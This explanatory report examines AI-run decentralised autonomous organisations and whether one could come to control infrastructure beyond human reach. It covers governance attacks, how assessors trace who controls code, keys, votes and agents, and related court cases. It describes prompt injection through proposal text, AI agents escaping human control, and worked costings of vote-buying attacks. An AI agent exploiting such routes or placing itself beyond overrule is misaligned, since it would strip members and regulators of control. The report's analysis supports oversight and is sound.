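# AI-run decentralised autonomous organisations and control over infrastructure

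## What an AI-run decentralised autonomous organisation is

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules and money in software on a blockchain, and its members usually govern it by voting with tradable tokens. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and services. In an AI-run DAO, an AI agent makes the routine decisions without a person approving each one. Programmers were already describing companies without managers in 2013, well before AI systems could have managed one, and by 2018 one writer had extended the idea to roads and power grids that own themselves. DAOs without AI are fairly common and are most established in finance, where their members set interest rates and risk limits for lending services.

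### How a proposal becomes a payment

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what. Many computers hold identical copies of it, and no single party owns them all. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, works without a bank. Users pay each other from pseudonymous addresses, specialised users called miners compete to add each new block of transactions, and everyone else accepts the block only if every transaction in it is valid. To spend from an address, a user needs its private key, the secret number that authorises payments. Anyone who has the key can move the money, and there is no account manager to appeal to.

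Later blockchains, most notably Ethereum, also store programs. A smart contract is one of these programs, and it moves assets when its conditions are met. A DAO consists of several smart contracts working together. Its treasury is the pool of assets they control, and its governance tokens are tradable units that give their holders votes.

Quayside DAO, an invented example, rents out computing capacity. Its treasury holds $4 million in dollar-pegged tokens, and 1 million governance tokens are in circulation. A member wants the DAO to buy $200,000 of servers. She writes a proposal containing an explanation for people to read and an instruction for the software to send 200,000 of the dollar-pegged tokens to the supplier's address. She signs it with her private key and submits it to the DAO's voting contract, which opens a seven-day vote.

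Each token counts for one vote. Holders sign their votes with their own keys or delegate their votes to another address. Under Quayside's rules, the proposal passes if at least 40,000 tokens are voted and a majority of those are in favour. By the deadline, one investor has cast 45,000 tokens in favour and sixty small holders have cast 9,000 against, so the proposal passes. After a two-day delay, the contract itself releases the $200,000, and no treasurer can refuse the payment.

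Every vote on a blockchain costs a fee, so in practice many DAOs vote on an ordinary website such as Snapshot and record only the final result on the chain. Balietti and colleagues point out that the people in charge may then not honour the vote. If somebody has to carry out the decision by hand, the payment is not automatic and depends on that person.

Quayside's lopsided result is also fairly typical. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each held more than 5% of the vote on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Average participation was about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. In mid-2024 a trader known as "Humpy" bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal that directed part of its reserves to a vault the trader controlled. Many members regarded this as an attack, although the proposal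 went through the normal voting procedure. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 investors and founders had soured on DAOs, partly because a few large holders so often decide votes.

### Where an AI agent can enter

In the mildest use, an agent advises a token holder by reading every proposal and telling her which ones affect her interests, but leaves the vote to her. Balietti and colleagues see this as a remedy for low turnout, since few people want to study lending parameters.

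The agent can also cast the vote. Aragon's *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, an article from a company that sells DAO software, suggests that holders delegate their tokens to an agent. The agent might approve only proposals that have gone through a seven-day waiting period, or reject any that would create more governance tokens and so dilute existing holders. Neither rule needs AI. In his 2016 essays on *AI DAOs*, Trent McConaghy, an AI researcher who became a blockchain entrepreneur, suggested that a token holder could hand over the vote before any AI was involved, to a program that approves everything. The holder could then replace that program with a random number generator, then a simple statistical classifier, and eventually a neural network that updates itself on results.

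Low turnout makes voting agents more powerful than their share of tokens suggests. In the Quayside vote, the owners of 946,000 of the million tokens did not vote. If the owners of 60,000 of those tokens, 6% of the total, had delegated them to a single agent, it would have outvoted everyone who took part. An AI could therefore come to run Quayside without any founder or regulator deciding that it should, if enough inattentive owners each had a sensible reason to delegate their votes to it.

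A more direct route is to give the agent some control of the treasury. Quayside's members might vote once to let it spend up to $50,000 a week on servers and electricity without a vote on each purchase. Ailve DAO is designed to go further. Balietti and colleagues describe it as an attempt at a DAO in which an AI agent analyses and votes on all proposals, can control the results and pays out the funds automatically. It comes from the showcase of ETHGlobal, which runs programming competitions, so it is better evidence that the parts can work together than that anyone has trusted such a system with much money.

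Finally, an agent can direct the whole business. It sets Quayside's prices, picks suppliers, hires people for work that software cannot do, and drafts proposals that it has enough votes to pass. There may still be human token holders, but they generally have small stakes and don't vote.

A DAO is AI-run once an AI agent's choices normally take effect without anyone approving them, whether through votes, spending authority or general management. A DAO that only takes advice from an AI does not qualify, because a person still decides, and neither does one where an agent votes for a handful of holders and usually loses. Running a DAO this way can also expose it to a new kind of attack. Balietti and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. In a DAO, anyone who can submit a proposal can put text in front of the agent. They also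 raise a slower problem, in which an owner who trusts the agent stops following events, so she does not notice when her instructions become outdated.

### DAOs without AI, AI-run companies and AI-run DAOs

Much of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". The Law Commission of England and Wales, in its summary *Decentralised autonomous organisations*, finds two meanings in use: independence from outside authorities, including governments and banks, and the automatic execution of smart contracts. Neither requires a machine that makes decisions. Quayside's contract, for example, paid for the servers automatically after people had made the decision.

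*Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) defines a DAO as a system that lets people govern themselves through self-executing rules on a public blockchain. It also reports an unsettled dispute over whether a DAO must operate without any human intervention or only has to be free from control by a small group. Many DAOs would fail even the second, weaker requirement. *Decentralized Organizations* (2025) concludes that autonomy and decentralisation are mainly aspirations that no DAO has fully achieved.

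The term "DAO" once meant something closer to the AI-run version. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, who went on to co-found Ethereum, sorted organisations by what sits at their centre and edges. He reserved "DAO" for those with automation at the centre and humans at the edges, doing the jobs that the software could not. If members made the decisions by voting, he called the result a decentralised organisation, without the "autonomous". He distinguished the two by whether a majority joining forces to steer the outcome counts as a fault, as it does in a DAO, or as the way the organisation is meant to work. By that standard Quayside, as its members first ran it, was not a DAO, and neither are most of the bodies that now use the name. Because current usage calls them DAOs anyway, the AI-run kind needs its own label.

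An AI-run company is a company, in an ordinary or special legal form, whose business is managed by an AI agent. It need not use a blockchain, and it may have a normal bank account and a registered office. A 2026 draft bill in Delaware would create a special form for one version, the artificial intelligence company. Suppose that Quayside Ltd, also invented, has the same servers and customers as Quayside DAO, one human shareholder, and an agent that makes every commercial decision. The two businesses could look identical to their customers.

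For a port authority or an electricity regulator, the danger depends on who makes an organisation's decisions and what those decisions govern, so the way an organisation stores its money is not enough to show whether it is a concern. An ordinary company has an easier start in some ways, since it can buy land, borrow and sign a lease on the day it registers. A DAO generally needs a legal wrapper to do this, meaning a company or association registered so that the DAO can own property, sign contracts and be sued. However, no bank can freeze a DAO's treasury on request. AI-run organisations of both kinds therefore matter, because companies can acquire physical assets more easily and DAOs' money is harder to reach. A DAO whose human members make the decisions can cause many other problems, including fraud, but it does not pose this danger unless its members start to delegate decisions to AI.

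### Where the idea came from

Daniel Larimer, a programmer developing a blockchain project called BitShares, coined the name "decentralised autonomous corporation", or DAC, in September 2013. (Early writers used "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably.) A week later his father Stan Larimer (2013), in *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, described Bitcoin as an "unmanned company" whose shares were its coins and whose employees were its miners. He adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots to say that a DAC must obey its published rules, not change them without its stakeholders' consent, and protect its own existence so far as the other two laws allow. He wanted creators to cut their ties to a DAC quickly, because governments can put pressure on creators. He argued that regulation would be unnecessary, undesirable and, "happily", impossible.

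Larimer wrote that a DAC could not hold physical goods or government-issued money and stay independent of outside forces. It also could not keep a private key secret, because anyone could read its software. Its sovereignty did not extend beyond its own blockchain. On this account, an unmanned company could run a currency or an exchange but could not own a warehouse.

Buterin took up the idea that same month in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (2013). He observed that factories had replaced manual workers with machines but kept the managers, and he asked whether one could do the opposite. He imagined writing a company's mission into code that would earn revenue, pay people for tasks and find hardware to run on. Larimer thought a DAC could not keep a private key, but Buterin treated this as an engineering problem. He proposed splitting the key among a thousand computers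 so that any 501 could sign a payment together and none would ever see the whole key. The same technique could run the corporation's AI, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of computers, reaching about a billion steps for a thousand of them. Buterin therefore kept the method for the core of the program and left harder thinking to outside contractors. In a follow-up, *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013), he identified the two capacities that mattered as the ability to think and the ability to hold capital.

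Ethereum later solved much of the problem of securing keys for treasuries, because a smart contract's code, rather than a secret key, controls the release of the assets it holds. An AI agent brings the problem back because it runs on somebody's computers and signs with a key that somebody may be able to copy.

The proposal expanded to physical assets in 2014, when Buterin wrote that decentralised organisations could potentially control vehicles, safety deposit boxes and buildings if ownership records for such things moved onto a blockchain. The same essay described an automated business that rents a server, sells computing services, and uses its profits to rent more servers and copy itself onto them. At first it could deal only with a fixed list of providers. More capable versions would learn to rent from any provider, then upgrade their own software, then move into new industries. Buterin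 distinguished this kind of software from a DAO, which relies heavily on people. An AI-run DAO with human contractors falls somewhere between the two.

In *AI DAOs*, McConaghy wrote that a blockchain would give an AI access to resources, the ability to amass more, and possibly freedom from human control. He predicted that "the first AI billionaire is coming." His example, ArtDAO, would generate an image, register it, sell copies, keep the proceeds and repeat the process. For a quick start, he proposed that token holders in The DAO, a venture fund on Ethereum that collapsed after a hack in 2016, hand their votes to software. Botto, a later project, roughly resembles ArtDAO. Fortune reported that a DAO manages Botto's AI artist. That DAO has human members, however, so the AI does not yet run the organisation.

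McConaghy extended the idea of AI DAOs to infrastructure in his June 2018 essay "Nature 2.0", which P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0* quotes at length. In the essay, a self-driving car that owns itself would collect fares, pay for fuel and maintenance, and pass the profit to a fund that pays everyone a basic income. McConaghy then applied the scheme to trucks, roads and power grids, and the basic-income network BIEN adds wind farms in its summary of the essay. He covered these other assets in one sentence, without explaining how they would be set up. Somebody must first buy the car, which his list of costs leaves out, and a power grid also needs land, permits, a licence and a huge amount of capital. The essay is very weak evidence that self-owning grids are feasible, but it shows that the ambition existed early on. McConaghy also saw the risk, calling AI DAOs a double-edged sword and warning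 that people might "inadvertently give all our control to the bots".

### What would all have to be true

The fear is that an organisation no person really directs could gain the power to decide how essential infrastructure is used, priced or withheld, and that people could not take that power back. For this to happen, six conditions must all hold at the same time.

1. The organisation decides for itself. An AI agent makes the choices that matter, and no human owner, developer or large token holder is quietly making them instead.
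2. It can own property and make contracts, in its own name or through a legal wrapper or a cooperative human.
3. It gets money, from investors, lenders, customers or trading, and can spend it on things in the physical world.
4. It runs a business competently for long enough to survive bad luck, fraud and competitors.
5. It buys key assets, or their owners entrust it with them. Control by contract is enough: an agent that operates a grid under a long contract may matter more than one that owns a few substations.
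6. Nobody can readily stop it, whether by cutting off its computing, seizing its assets, revoking its licence or outvoting it.

The six conditions in this chain are more likely to all hold than they would be if they were independent, because meeting some makes others more likely. If they were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, all six would hold about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). The 70% is invented, but independence is the worse assumption. An agent that runs a business well will find it easier to raise money, and owners will be more willing to trust it with assets. Once it operates something that a city needs every day, switching it off means interrupting the service, so meeting the fifth condition makes the sixth more likely.

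## Finding out who or what makes the decisions

The first of the six conditions is that an AI agent, rather than a person behind it, makes the choices that matter. An organisation's own description is weak evidence of who decides. Founders may announce that an AI is in charge to attract attention or avoid blame, and they may call a DAO community-run when an agent casts most of the votes. An assessor learns more by asking who can change the outcome: who can change the code, who holds the private keys, who holds the votes, who chose the AI model and its instructions, and who hosts it and pays for its computing. The order matters because power over an earlier item often overrides power over a later one. For example, a developer who can rewrite the voting contract can change the outcome without holding any votes.

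### Who can change the code

Large DAOs on Ethereum usually publish their source code on Etherscan, a website that compiles the code and checks that it matches the running program. An assessor, or a programmer working for one, looks for functions that only certain addresses may use and traces who controls those addresses. Ideally the only such address is the voting contract, so nobody can change the rules without a vote.

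In *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024), Ma, Jiang and colleagues automated this check for 16,427 DAOs that vote on a blockchain. In more than 600 of them, about 4%, parties whom the researchers could not identify controlled privileged functions. At one, called mini dao, an account chosen by the developer could change both the length of a vote and the voting power that a proposal needed, and so could pass or block any proposal. The researchers also found a DAO whose developer could destroy the governance contract and put a new one at the same address, so a favourable audit of the old code would not show whether the new code was safe.

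Sound code can still carry out a harmful proposal. In July 2022 an attacker at a DAO called YAM reused the text of an earlier proposal about returning rewards, but attached code that would give the attacker ownership of the governance contract. Members who read only the text could not have known this. Only 34% of the proposals that Ma and colleagues examined described what their code would do, and fewer than a third of those described it completely. An AI agent that votes based only on the description has the same weakness. But AI can also help detect these attacks. The researchers used language models to compare text with code, and their methods caught all 13 recent attacks in their test.

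### Who holds the private keys

Many DAOs keep their money in a multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when a set number of keyholders sign, for example four out of seven. The blockchain shows the signers' addresses and how many must sign, but not who the signers are, and one person may control all seven addresses. An assessor therefore needs to find out who the signers are, and preferably obtain a record of when they refused to carry out a vote or acted without one.

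Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Half of them vote off the blockchain and so depend on trusted parties to carry out the result. Ma and colleagues left such DAOs out of their count, which is one reason their 4% is much lower. Botto, the DAO with the AI artist, is in the half that relies on trusted keyholders.

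Keyholders may also have emergency powers that ordinary members never see in use. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) cites a case from November 2025 in which a thief stole tokens issued by StakeWise, a service for earning income on ether. A seven-member emergency group destroyed the stolen tokens and issued replacements to the DAO, recovering $20.7 million. Few people would object to the result, but anyone assessing who controls StakeWise has to include those seven members.

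The assessor also has to find out whether an AI agent signs payments alone or only prepares them for a person to sign. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that blockchain agents often need access to their users' private keys, and they describe designs in which a person approves each transaction. Such a design is reassuring only if the person sometimes refuses, because someone who approves every payment within two seconds of receiving it isn't really making decisions, despite holding a key.

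### Who holds the votes

Counting token holders is the usual mistake in identifying who makes a DAO's decisions. Token balances are public, but holders can delegate their votes or not vote at all. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) uses records collected for 54 DAOs in October 2026, with delegate data for 52. In the median DAO, the largest delegate had 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest had 98%. Median turnout was 4.3% of all tokens.

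A quorum, the minimum number of votes for a valid decision, offers less protection than it seems to. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could calculate this, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. That delegate could still lose, because a proposal also needs a majority of the votes cast. The 42% is also a share of delegated votes only, and often most tokens are not delegated.

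Ownership is concentrated too. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that the top ten holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of 48 DAOs. In 36 of these DAOs, tokens carry no vote until the holder registers them, and on average holders had registered only 21% of the tokens in circulation. Many of the unregistered tokens are held on exchanges. When Binance, the largest crypto exchange, registered to vote in the trading service Uniswap in 2022, a public outcry forced it to withdraw, and it called the registration a mistake. Lido, which pools users' ether to earn income, does not require registration, and Binance holds enough Lido tokens to decide any vote.

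Votes can also end up with someone who has little stake in the result. Some DAOs give voting rights only to holders who lock up their tokens. At Curve, another trading service, the lock can last as long as four years. Holders who want the income without the wait give their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, has 53% of the votes at Curve and 46% at another DAO, Frax. A list of the original investors would therefore be of very little use in finding out who decides.

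Complexity Science Hub's *Who Really Calls the Shots in Crypto Decision-Making?* summarises a study of 872 DAOs. Contributors (developers, administrators and project owners) held a majority of votes in 7.54% of the DAOs, and in about 20% they had decided at least one proposal on their own.

Many addresses have no known name attached. According to AMBCrypto, between a third and almost half of the top voters could not be identified in the DAOs covered by a March 2026 European Central Bank paper. An unidentified voter might be a fund, one person with several addresses or an AI agent. Votes that arrive seconds after each proposal suggest software, but this could be a person's simple script rather than an AI agent. Even a named voter may be acting for somebody else. Tan, Merk and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in DAOs*, warn of "dark DAOs", cartels that secretly buy votes.

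The number of people who decide DAO votes may be shrinking. DL News described a report on six DAOs, which found that fewer people voted but more votes were cast, apparently because holders were lending their tokens to professional delegates. If so, an AI agent would have to replace only a handful of delegates to decide most votes.

### What a majority costs

Build Finance DAO lost control of its treasury through an ordinary vote. It started around September 2020 as a fund for new ventures that would adopt its BUILD token. In February 2022 one member gathered enough tokens to propose taking over the power to issue new ones. The first attempt failed and the second passed, leaving the other members with no say. That member sold off the DAO's holdings, issued more than a billion new tokens, and made about 160 ether, then worth roughly $470,000. The money went through mixing services, which hide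 where funds come from, and members' requests for its return failed. The voting contract could not identify who controlled the votes, and would have accepted the same votes from a program.

Lockgate DAO, an invented example, shows how to estimate the risk. It has 100 million tokens at $1 each and a treasury of $40 million. Turnout is 10%, close to the mean of 9.4% that Madhwal and colleagues measured, so about 10 million tokens normally vote. A buyer who acquires just over 10 million tokens from people who don't vote can outvote all the usual voters combined. This costs about $10 million at the current price. If she can then pass a proposal that sends her the whole treasury, she gains about $30 million even if her tokens become worthless. Her purchases would push the price up, but she would still profit at any average price below $4.

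The treasury figure needs checking first, because a DAO's own tokens would probably collapse in value after the theft. If $25 million of Lockgate's $40 million is in its own tokens, only $15 million is worth stealing, and she breaks even at an average price of $1.50. Such holdings are common. Pahari and colleagues found that 28 of the 48 DAOs they studied held at least 10% of their own issued tokens in their treasuries.

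A modest quorum, such as 5 million votes, would not protect Lockgate, because the buyer alone would have twice that many. Requiring 20 million votes in favour would double her cost to about $20 million, but at normal turnout Lockgate could no longer pass any proposal. Madhwal and colleagues found 11 DAOs with a similar problem: their quorums exceeded the total votes that holders had delegated.

Delays help if somebody can use the time. A delay before voting opens gives inactive holders a chance to register. If the owners of 15 million idle tokens vote against the buyer, she needs more than 25 million tokens instead of 10 million. A delay after the vote lets people see the payment coming and sell their tokens, but the payment still goes through unless somebody has the power to cancel it.

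A buyer can also hide her voting power until just before voting ends. The attackers at Compound did this in July 2024, after two similar proposals of theirs had failed. Pahari and colleagues calculate that 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal won by fewer than 50,000 votes. Opponents would have had time to respond if the rules had extended voting after a late surge or allowed only votes against on the final day. Only four of the 48 DAOs had such protections.

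A veto changes this calculation most, because nobody can buy one on an exchange. Pahari and colleagues identified ten attacks in which someone bought or borrowed voting power. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party had the power to veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. But a veto is no use if its holder isn't paying attention, and Yuan Finance lost to an attacker even though it had a vetoer. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs had no such oversight. DAOstar's *Can We Delegate Decentralization?* describes a plan at Optimism, an Ethereum-based network, to give separate vetoes to four groups, including users and token holders. If Lockgate instead gives a veto to a five-person council, it will be much harder to rob, but the council will also be able to block anything the members want.

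Long lock-ups look effective in practice. Pahari and colleagues report no token-purchase attacks on DAOs that make voters lock their tokens, and they argue that an attacker would be stuck with tokens that were losing value. I would not rely on that argument for Lockgate, where the buyer comes out $30 million ahead even if the tokens become worthless. The argument is stronger when the attacker wants a smaller payment and plans to resell the tokens.

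These sums are the same whether or not the buyer is human. An AI agent that gathers delegated votes, as in the Quayside example, would not need to buy tokens, so the token price would not reveal its growing voting power.

### Who chose the model and its instructions

An agent with a majority of the votes may still be under someone else's control. Its instructions might tell it to prefer a certain supplier, so that whoever wrote them has in effect chosen the supplier before any proposal appears. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that agent voting could concentrate influence in those who control sophisticated agent systems. Good evidence of who controls an agent would include the exact model version, the full instructions, and a log of every change naming who made it. The assessor can then run old proposals through the same model and instructions and check whether the results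 roughly match the recorded votes.

The published instructions may not be the ones in use, or they may tell the agent to follow a web page that the founder edits every morning. A founder could also leave the instructions alone, run the agent five times on the same proposal and submit the answer she likes best, so the log should cover every run. The model's supplier can also change how the agent votes by updating the model, without anyone in the DAO having asked for it.

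Most documented uses of AI in DAOs are still advisory. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) surveys systems that classify proposals, summarise them for different groups, recommend votes and draft new proposals. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes AgentDAO, which turns a plain-language request into proposal code.

Researchers have also tested whether AI agents would vote the way DAOs did. In *DAO-AI* (2025), an agent's votes on past proposals matched the final outcome about 93% of the time, more often than the average human voter's did. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that Capponi and colleagues also found strong agreement in a test on 3,383 past proposals from eight major DAOs. The two papers probably describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent results.

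The 93% is less impressive than it sounds, because in a DAO where nearly every proposal passes, a program that always votes yes would also score very well. A language model's training data may include the results of old votes, and nobody was trying to trick the agent during the test. The experiment does show that an AI delegate could vote for months without standing out from the human majority, but it gives little evidence of how the agent would handle the rare proposal designed to rob the treasury.

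*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes steps towards removing people from the vote altogether. In the last step, software identifies the groups that a proposal affects and creates an AI agent to represent each one. The agents score the proposal against a fixed list of weighted criteria, and the DAO accepts the combined score as its decision. Somebody still has to choose the criteria and weights, and a different weighting might reverse the decision.

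Few live projects appear to use AI agents in governance. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, and only 10 described agents as taking part in governance. These included Governatooorr, a voting delegate from the company Autonolas, and ai16z, a venture DAO led by an agent. The count relies on the projects' own descriptions, so it does not show how many votes the agents cast or whether they changed any results.

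### Who hosts the agent and pays for it

On an ordinary rented server, the person with administrator access can usually read the agent's memory, copy its private key and replace its program. An investigator can ask for the hosting contract, the invoices and the list of people who can log in as evidence of who has this access. A DAO may truthfully say that its agent pays its own bills from the treasury even when the hosting account is in the founder's name and the founder has the password. If the agent sends queries to a commercial AI model over the internet, the model's provider could also alter the answers or cut off access.

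Secure hardware can put the private key out of the administrator's reach by using a sealed area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. It generally works as follows.

1. The operator loads a program into the sealed area, and the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program creates a private key inside the sealed area. The chip encrypts this part of the memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read the key.
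3. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that links the program's fingerprint to the blockchain address that the key controls.
4. Outsiders check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compute the fingerprint of the published source code themselves, and see whether the two fingerprints match.

If everything matches and the chip has no flaw, the assessor knows which program has the key and that nobody can simply copy the key. She does not yet know that an AI makes the decisions, because a ten-line program that signs whatever the founder sends would produce an equally valid attestation. She has to read the program and look for an update function, an administrator password, or instructions that arrive from outside. She also needs to know whether the AI model runs inside the sealed area. If the program gets its answers from another machine, whoever controls that machine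 could control the decisions.

If the only copy of a key is in one chip, the treasury is lost when the chip fails. A careful designer will therefore include a way to recover the key, and whoever controls the recovery effectively holds a key too. The machine's owner can also switch it off. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes running agents in attested enclaves while separate bodies set their rules and check their work. The paper offers a design rather than results from a working business, and Ruan's foundation is promoting the system.

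### From adviser to sole charge

Romandini and colleagues grade blockchain agents by whether a user gives them a question to answer, an instruction to follow or a goal to pursue. *Decentralised Autonomous Organizations* (Borgogno and Martino, 2024) places whole DAOs on a spectrum from participatory ones, where software adds up members' votes, to algorithmic ones, where software makes the management decisions. Neither scale covers who could overrule the software, so the scale below includes this.

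| Grade | What the AI agent does | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adviser | Summarises proposals and recommends votes | Make and carry out every decision |
| 2. Assistant | Drafts proposals and prepares payments | Approve or reject each one |
| 3. Delegate | Votes as it chooses, but usually cannot decide the result | Outvote it |
| 4. Limited manager | Makes routine decisions within a budget or other limits | Change the limits and decide everything outside them |
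| 5. General manager | Makes nearly all decisions, with a majority of votes or equivalent powers | Replace the model, change the code or use a veto |
| 6. Sole charge | Makes all decisions and controls its own code, keys and hosting | Nothing that would reliably overrule it |

A DAO counts as AI-run from grade 4. Governatooorr, as its makers describe it, is at grade 3. The final version of QOC DAO would reach only grade 5, because people could still change its criteria. None of the projects named here comes with evidence of grade 6. An organisation that claimed that grade would have to show that the answers to all five questions lead back to the agent.

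The difference between grades 5 and 6 can be smaller in practice than on paper. Suppose an agent runs Lockgate and the five-person council still has its veto. If the council members no longer read the proposals, Lockgate normally operates close to grade 6, even though its documents put it at grade 5. An assessor can check whether the council still uses its veto by asking which proposal it last stopped, and why.

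## Checking whether it can own property and make contracts

An organisation can hold tokens without any legal standing, because a blockchain checks only keys and code. To own a building or borrow from a bank, it has to meet the second condition, which is being able to own property and make contracts, in its own name or through somebody else. The law gives these abilities to legal persons. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, by the law professor Shawn Bayern (2017), defines a legal person as anything to which the law can ascribe a right, duty or power. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but AI systems currently are not, so an AI-run organisation has to act through a legal person.

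Quayside DAO, the invented computing business, has a treasury of $4 million, but it would need more than money to move its servers into a building of its own. The seller may accept tokens, but the land registry needs the name of an owner. The electricity network will want a signed connection agreement and somebody to pay if Quayside's equipment damages the grid. An environmental regulator issues permits for backup generators to operators it can fine. A bank needs a borrower it can sue and a mortgage granted by the building's legal owner.

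One of Quayside's members could buy the building in her own name and promise to use it as the DAO directs. She would then be the legal owner, her creditors might be able to seize the building, and the DAO might struggle to enforce her promise. An assessor should therefore check whose name is on the title, the connection agreement and the loan before reading anything the DAO has published about itself.

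### Operating without a legal wrapper

An unregistered DAO is still subject to the law. In California, people who run a business for profit together as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to form a partnership. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a creditor can collect the full amount from any one of them.

Two of the three main cases involve the same lending and trading service, bZx. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran it through a company until August 2021, when they dissolved the company and passed control to a DAO. Kistner said on a public call that regulators could then ask the founders to comply and the founders could do nothing, because "we've given it all to the community". That November, a bZx developer opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email. This gave a thief the developer's private key, which the thief used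 to steal about $55 million of users' money.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), nineteen users who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each sued for negligence. The DAO had offered compensation, but the users alleged that it would take thousands of years to pay in full. The US District Court for the Southern District of California ruled that they had plausibly alleged a partnership among all the DAO's token holders. Holders could vote on hiring and policy, and on whether to share out the treasury among themselves, much as a company pays a dividend. The defendants objected that unlimited liability for every token holder would radically expand partnership law. The judge was unsympathetic because the founders had chosen not to register the DAO in a form with limited liability.

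The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued the successor organisation, Ooki DAO, for running an illegal trading platform. Its theory of membership was narrower than the one in Sarcuni. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the regulator's view that a holder joins the group by voting her tokens. Ooki DAO had no office where the CFTC could deliver its papers, so the regulator used the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum, and the court accepted this method. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the court found that the CFTC had sufficiently pleaded that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, meaning a group with a common purpose and no charter.

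In June 2023 the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment against the DAO in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), because the DAO had not defended itself. According to the CFTC (2023), the court held that a DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and can therefore break that law. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and a permanent trading ban, and ordered the DAO and any company hosting its website to take the site down. The CFTC had already found the founders liable in a separate order, both for their old company and as members of the DAO. The holding that a DAO is a "person" is weaker authority than a contested ruling would be, because the DAO never argued against it.

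The third case tested the defence that a DAO is only software. Lido, the service that pools users' ether, managed assets worth more than $30 billion and allegedly had over 70 employees when Andrew Samuels sued it. He had bought about 132 of its tokens and sold them at a loss, and he argued that Lido should have registered them as securities. The company Dolphin CL asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Lido was software that nobody owned or operated. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), because voting on business decisions and hiring staff are "the actions of an entity run by people".

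Samuels argued that large token holders who could take a meaningful part in running the business were partners, but he did not claim that every token holder was. The court considered this theory for four investors. Paradigm had bought 10% of the tokens and helped to guide Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would participate in governance, and Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for selling more tokens to itself. The judge kept all three in the case but dismissed Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed only that it had bought tokens and that Lido had praised its expertise. He also left open the possibility that evidence would show a smaller partnership of only the founders, or a larger one of everybody who had voted or held a token.

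In both *Sarcuni* and *Lido*, the judges assumed that the plaintiffs' facts were true and ruled on whether a claim could proceed. A later appeal did not settle the question either. *9th Circuit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the federal appeal court covering California decided only that partners in a DAO had waited too long to demand private arbitration of a claim by token buyers. *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO* (Hoppe, November 2026) still described a general partnership as one of the classifications courts often fall back on.

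Suppose a fire at Quayside destroys equipment that belongs to its customers, and they win $10 million. The treasury pays $4 million and is then empty. If Quayside is a partnership, the customers can demand the remaining $6 million from the investor with 45,000 tokens, although she holds only 4.5% of the total. She can ask the other partners to contribute if she can find out who they are. Those partners would include the sixty small holders under the Sarcuni ruling, but under Samuels's theory the small holders would probably owe nothing. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, points out that someone who buys tokens later might also take on existing debts.

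An AI agent makes this harder to apply. Dolphin's argument failed because people were voting and working at Lido, so it would be stronger for a DAO that has no staff and whose votes all come from one agent. A partnership also needs at least two persons. If one woman owns every token and an agent does all the work, there is no partnership, but a court could treat the business and its debts as hers. If the agent controls the tokens and no human has a claim to them, a court would have to look for somebody else, most likely whoever started the agent or profits from it, which none of the three cases required.

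Holders who have delegated their votes to an agent would be partners under *Sarcuni* because they own tokens. Their position under *Samuels v. Lido DAO* is less clear, but a large holder who can take her votes back at any time arguably still has the capacity to participate, even if she no longer reads proposals.

Partnership status brings some benefits, since a partnership in California can own land and sue. But a registrar would want to know who is authorised to sign for it, and few banks would lend to a group whose members are mostly anonymous and change every day. An AI-run DAO that wants physical assets therefore has good reason to get a legal wrapper.

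### Registering under a DAO statute

In most American states, the standard legal form for a small business is the limited liability company (LLC). Its owners, called members, normally lose at most what they put in, and they can write its operating agreement largely as they please. Wyoming adapted this form for DAOs in 2021. The law professor Carla Reyes says the Wyoming law clarified that "algorithmically managed" businesses could form LLCs.

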